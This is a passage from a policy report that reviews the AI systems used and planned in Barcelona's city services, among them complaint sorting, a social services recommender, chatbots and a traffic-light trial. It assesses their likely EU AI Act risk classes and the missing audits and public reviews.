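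The researchers then asked municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society organisations to map how the system worked in practice. This exercise identified hazards that the researchers could not have found from the register alone, including wrongful refusal of benefits, declining performance and people's inability to contest a wrong decision. With only eight participants, the study cannot show how often registers miss such hazards, but it is good evidence that an outsider can read a careful entry and still not know whether the safeguards it describes work.

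Barcelona's design would be better than most in this respect. If the city followed the protocol, readers would have the experts' impact study and an outside auditor's report next to the city's own description. They could check whether the auditor had found the problems the experts had warned of. Few residents would read these documents, but journalists, ombudsmen and campaign groups could. Nieuwenhuizen also recommends designing registers for such intermediaries if the aim is to hold public bodies to account.

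She found that a register also helps the administration itself, because filling in an entry makes officials think about whether a system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks. Barcelona's request form already includes some of the same questions for departments. But while the answers stay inside the council, nobody outside it can tell if a department has answered badly or never filled in the form.

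## AI systems in city services and the evidence that they were reviewed

Barcelona has no public register of the AI used in its services, so the main lists are the examples that the council chose for its 2021 and 2026 strategies. The council gives no risk class for any of the five entries in the 2026 list, so the classes below are estimates based on the protocol.

| System | Known start | Who decides | Likely risk class |
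| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MARIO, which sorts complaints | In testing by April 2021 | The resident picks the category | Minimal |
| Social services tool | In three centres by April 2021 | The professional on the case | High |
| Benefit chatbots | Not stated, probably after April 2021 | Nobody; they give information | Limited |
| Robots for licences and tax work | 2019 and 2020 | Not stated | Minimal, if the protocol covers them |
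| Contract-file assistant | Not stated, probably after April 2021 | Not stated | Minimal |

The council mentions no risk report, impact study or audit when it describes these systems, but someone may still have reviewed them. The city was supposed to publish its reviews in the register, so BIT could have a finished report and nowhere to publish it. MARIO, the social services tool and the robots also predate the protocol, which does not mention systems already in use.

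### Sorting complaints with MARIO

Residents send about 260,000 messages a year through IRIS, the city's service for complaints, queries and suggestions. They choose a topic from a large tree of categories, and their choice determines which department receives the message. A wrong choice delays the reply or leads to an unsuitable one. MARIO analyses the resident's description of the problem and suggests the most likely categories, from which the resident picks one. The developers built MARIO with open-source tools and past messages whose categories they had already checked.

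In 2021 Barcelona City Council reported that half of all messages had needed reassigning before MARIO was introduced, and that the success rate with MARIO was above 85%. That is a fall from about 130,000 misdirected messages a year to fewer than 39,000.

The council gives no test method with these figures, and they may not measure the same thing. The first is the share of messages that staff had to move. The second could be the share that reached the right department, or the share for which MARIO's suggestions included the right category, even if residents then picked the wrong one. The technology institute also concluded from the pilot that IRIS had too many categories and recommended merging some. If the council did so, part of the improvement could come from the shorter list, which would help people as well as software.

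The figures are also old. The council first published them while MARIO was still in testing, then repeated them in March 2026 as the system's results. After five years of normal use, better evidence should be available.

MARIO's risk is probably minimal, because the resident makes the choice and staff can redirect a message. The pilot included a technical evaluation of ways to classify text, with lessons about data quality, anonymisation and computing costs. This evaluation is the closest thing to a review that the council describes for any of the five systems, but it covered performance. A rights review might have checked whether MARIO works as well in Spanish as in Catalan, or for people who write either language badly.

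### The social services tool

The social services tool matters most because it can influence what help people in difficulty are offered. In 2021 Barcelona's forty social services centres had more than 700 social workers, psychologists and social educators, and received about 50,000 first visits a year. People came because of money problems, mental illness, alcoholism, care needs or violence from a partner.

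After an interview, the social worker writes up the problem and the help offered. The city's internal system codes each case by demand (D), problem (P) and resource (R). Suppose a woman asks for help with her rent (D). The social worker finds that she has cut her working hours to care for her father, who has dementia (P), and refers her for emergency aid and home help (R). The software learns from many records which resources usually go with which problems. For a new case, it identifies the problems and suggests resources, and the social worker makes the decision.

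In 2021 the council said the training data contained 300,000 interviews, but in 2026 it gave the number as 200,000. Developers may have removed poor records or trained a new version, or one figure may be wrong. The council had applied the results in three centres in 2021, but it does not state how many centres now use the tool, how often professionals accept the suggestions or whether clients are better off.

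The tool's main weakness is that it learns from records of what workers offered, which is not always what helped. If workers used to offer migrants fewer places in a programme because of language barriers, the software could learn to do the same. It can also fall behind changes in the law. Spain introduced a national minimum income in 2020, and a model trained only on earlier interviews could not suggest it.

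There is still a reasonable case for the tool. Many interviews resemble earlier ones, and no worker can remember every scheme. A suggestion could remind a new employee of a resource that an experienced colleague would have thought of. Workers can also ignore the suggestion, which is a safeguard if they have time to think about each case.

A second use of the tool makes that safeguard less certain. In 2021 the council had a project to evaluate services by comparing professionals' decisions with the machine's, and to combine the administrative records of people seeking social aid to follow their progress. By 2026 it described the comparisons as a current use of the tool, but it did not explain what happens when a professional and the machine disagree. The professional may have missed something, or may know something that the records do not show. If managers treated the machine's answer as the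 standard, the professionals who are supposed to supervise the machine would have a reason to follow it.

The tool would probably be high-risk under the protocol, since it affects access to essential public services. The council could argue that the tool only advises, and the EU AI Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence a decision. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and a tool that infers someone's problems from an interview probably does so. In 2021 the council's own criteria for high risk included any application with legal effects on a person's rights.

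In 2021 the council also promised to carry out at least one audit every two years and to include high-risk systems already in operation. The audits were to check algorithms and data for bias by gender, language, origin, ethnicity, beliefs, age, education, disability, health and economic situation, and the city was to act on the findings as soon as possible. If the social services tool counted as a system in operation, at least two audits should have taken place by the end of 2026. The council could argue that the tool was only a pilot in April 2021, since the annex describing it lists pilot cases.

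By June 2022 the council was planning stricter control of new systems. In slides published as AI Watch's *Barcelona's AI strategy & success stories*, it listed an impact assessment, audits and "prior approval by the advisory committee" for high-risk systems. Six months later, the protocol assigned the experts a study but did not let them veto a system. The study would have become compulsory for the social services tool only if the city had put a new version out to tender.

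The city has probably also carried out a privacy assessment. EU data protection law requires an impact assessment before an organisation processes sensitive data on a large scale, and these interviews cover health problems and domestic violence. The law does not generally require the organisation to publish the assessment, so the city may have examined the privacy risks thoroughly without making its findings public. But a privacy assessment would not necessarily test whether the suggestions are good, or equally good for everyone.

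### Benefit chatbots

The council has put chatbots on the web page that promotes various social benefits. They answer questions in several languages and more than one medium. The council does not name the benefits, the supplier or the start date, and it reports no figures on use or accuracy. The chatbots are not among the pilots it described in 2021, so they probably came later, though not necessarily after the protocol.

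Chatbots could help people learn what public aid is available. In 2021 the council cited European research finding that up to 30% of people eligible for public aid do not apply because they do not know it exists. Chatbots that only give information would be in the limited-risk class, but the risk would rise if they assessed who qualifies. Even now, a wrong answer could persuade someone not to apply, and the council would have no refused application from which to detect the error.

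### Office robots and the contract assistant

The software robots at the municipal tax institute (Institut Municipal d'Hisenda) use a simpler technology, robotic process automation, which imitates the steps a person takes on a computer, such as copying data from one form to another. In 2020 the institute began a pilot to automate repetitive work on insolvency proceedings. The Eixample district had already used a robot in 2019 for permits to occupy public space on Sant Jordi, the April festival of books and roses. In 2020 another robot processed applications to extend café terraces during the pandemic. The council reports that the robots saved staff time but does not say how much.

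The council acknowledged in 2021 that this technology is not strictly AI, yet it put the robots first among its AI initiatives in 2026. The protocol may not cover a robot that only copies data, because such a robot does not predict, classify, recommend or decide. If a robot completed an official act by itself, the 2022 decree on automated acts would be the more relevant safeguard. The council does not state whether any robot does this.

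The contract-file assistant is a generative AI pilot that helps write reports for the limited internal check required before the city commits money to a contract. This check covers a set list of essential points, such as whether the budget has enough money. The council does not give the pilot's start date, supplier or error rate, or say how staff check the drafts.

This system is probably minimal-risk, because it deals with files instead of residents' entitlements. But if the assistant overlooked a missing document and the official relied on the draft, the city could approve an irregular contract, which could be expensive. A simple test would be to run the assistant on old files with known faults and count how many of the faults it misses.

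### Systems missing from the 2026 list

The 2026 list includes only highlights, and the council has described other systems elsewhere, including two of the 2021 pilots. In one, the technology institute and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center were looking for links between IRIS messages and events in the city, so that departments could anticipate complaints. They planned to anonymise the messages first and were considering adding data from the city's telephone helpline, which received about 8,000 calls a day.

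The other was the system used on beaches in summer 2020. Cameras took an image every five minutes, and a server anonymised it and estimated how much sand was free. Staff used the information to decide whether to close a beach, and residents could check online how full it was. The council described the accuracy as acceptable but gave no figure. It also contradicted itself about whether the system counted people, first writing that it did not and then explaining how it did.

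The Institut Municipal d'Informàtica (now BIT) listed two more projects. ARI is a companion robot for older or dependent people, with remote care and configurable AI functions. *Mis ayudas* ("My benefits") is an anonymous online calculator that estimates which payments a person can claim and how much they would receive. The calculator may use only fixed rules, but an error in it could matter more to a poor household than an error by MARIO.

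### Pilots in Barcelona Innova Lab

The mobility branch of Barcelona Innova Lab is a partnership of the council, BIT Habitat and the trade-fair organiser Fira de Barcelona. It sets a problem, invites proposals and pays part of the winners' costs.

In one such pilot, the company Hayden AI fitted cameras to four buses on lines H12 and D20 to detect vehicles blocking bus lanes and stops, according to Barcelona City Council's *Pilot project with AI to improve the speed of urban bus services* (2025). The cameras automatically take photographs and video of each infringement and its surroundings, and the system produces statistics. The project was one of two winners announced in the council's *Turning bus stops into data centres and cameras with AI*. It received a six-month test and 100,000 euros, half of its total cost.

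TMB, the bus operator, stated that the system uploads only the data needed to detect violations and find where buses lose most speed. This limit is useful, but it doesn't establish how long the images are kept or whether they show number plates or faces. The risk is fairly low if the recordings are used only for statistics. Using them to fine drivers would require a closer review, because an error would cost a particular person money.

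The best-documented selection procedure is for a 2025 competition on traffic noise. Fira de Barcelona's *Bases y convocatoria reguladoras del reto urbano* (2025) offered up to 200,000 euros in total and limited funding for each project to 100,000 euros and 80% of its eligible costs. Applicants first sent a form and an outline of up to four pages on the project's excellence, impact and implementation. Up to ten could then submit a full proposal. The winners had to run their pilots for at least six months and report results within three months of the end.

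These rules required companies to set minimum targets for each indicator and allowed the organisers to reject a proposal without clear ones. They also commit public bodies to ethical standards in general terms. But targets for a project's benefits do not show whether anyone assessed its risks. Fira de Barcelona later announced two winners that identify the sources of traffic noise. Such sensors might also pick up conversations, so a review should establish whether they store sound or only the result of the analysis.

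The organisers fund a project instead of buying a product, so the ordinary tender safeguards do not apply automatically. The published descriptions of the bus and noise pilots mention neither the agreement the protocol requires for pilots nor the optional assessment by the Advisory Council. An agreement could still exist, since the city would need some terms with a company that puts cameras on its buses.

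The city is also preparing an ordinance on test spaces, which it was still drafting in March 2026. The mayor created an advisory commission on experimentation and innovation by decree in September 2024, and a public consultation on the ordinance followed in October, according to the council's timetable. The council argued that some innovations take too long to test or cannot be tested under current rules. Under action 17 of its new strategy, the city also plans a method for AI pilots that would assess risks and effects on rights, involve the Advisory Council and allow the city to stop a pilot.

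### The traffic-light trial of 2027

The next large test is of AI to manage traffic lights. First, under Barcelona City Council's *Agreement to apply artificial intelligence to manage traffic lights* (2025), the Polytechnic University of Catalonia was to study the current system, look at methods used elsewhere and draw up a road map. Barna News' *Barcelona to Test AI Traffic Light System in 2027* (2026) reports that the city chose two projects from 26 proposals in November 2026. Each receives 100,000 euros. One is Mobia, a digital twin (a computer model of the real network) by the company Acisa.

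The other, MATCAB, is by the research centre CIMNE and the company Kapsch TrafficCom. It combines past and live data on traffic, buses, cyclists and pedestrians, and proposes changes to the traffic lights in real time. Its software learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) in a simulation. It coordinates neighbouring junctions so that clearing one does not move the queue to the next.

The four-month test is due in late 2027. When the city invited proposals, Ara's *Barcelona will test AI-powered solutions to improve traffic light management* reported that pilots would start at the end of that year, so the trial appears to be about a year late. MATCAB's developers aim to cut average waits for pedestrians and cyclists by 5% and episodes of severe congestion by 10%, and to make journeys faster and more reliable on main bus routes such as the H8.

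MATCAB's risk class is debatable. The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in road traffic management, and the council listed transport as a high-risk sector in 2021. But MATCAB cannot shorten the minimum pedestrian crossing time or override priority for emergency vehicles. If these limits are enforced outside the AI, MATCAB may not count as a safety component.

A review would still be useful, because someone has to decide how to weigh a minute of a driver's time against a minute of a pedestrian's. In reinforcement learning, developers build such choices into the score that the software is trained to maximise. Barna News mentions neither the 2022 protocol nor a review by the Advisory Council, but a short news item might well leave them out. The trial is also about a year away, so the city still has time to assess it.

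### New uses planned from 2026

The council's operational plan for new uses would take AI much further into its services. The ideas include:

- conversational agents for general enquiries and social care
- AI on telephone lines, including to manage calls or emergency services
- transcription of meetings, translation and anonymisation of documents
- agents that speed up business licences
- assistants for financial control and for drafting tender documents

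The plan is also meant to cover housing, education, public safety and mobility. Its projects are at every stage from first idea to working service, and their risks differ widely. A transcription tool needs little more than a careful editor, but the EU AI Act classes software that ranks emergency calls as high-risk. A social care agent could fall into either group, depending on whether it explains a benefit or helps decide who gets it.

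In late 2025 the technology institute scheduled an AI adoption platform for the first quarter of 2026 and the deployment of AI uses for the third, according to Ajuntament de Barcelona's *D’IMI a BIT*. It also planned to "consolidate" the AI office, which suggests that some form of the office existed before the 2026 strategy presented it as new. A video surveillance platform was due in the second quarter, but the institute did not state whether the platform would use AI to analyse images.

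When the council adopted its strategy in March 2026, it planned to start the new projects within weeks, before some of the safeguards were in place. It still had to approve the contract clauses, revise the protocol and write the method for pilots. Departments could use the 2022 procedure in the meantime, but the council has not shown a completed risk report or impact study for any system so far.
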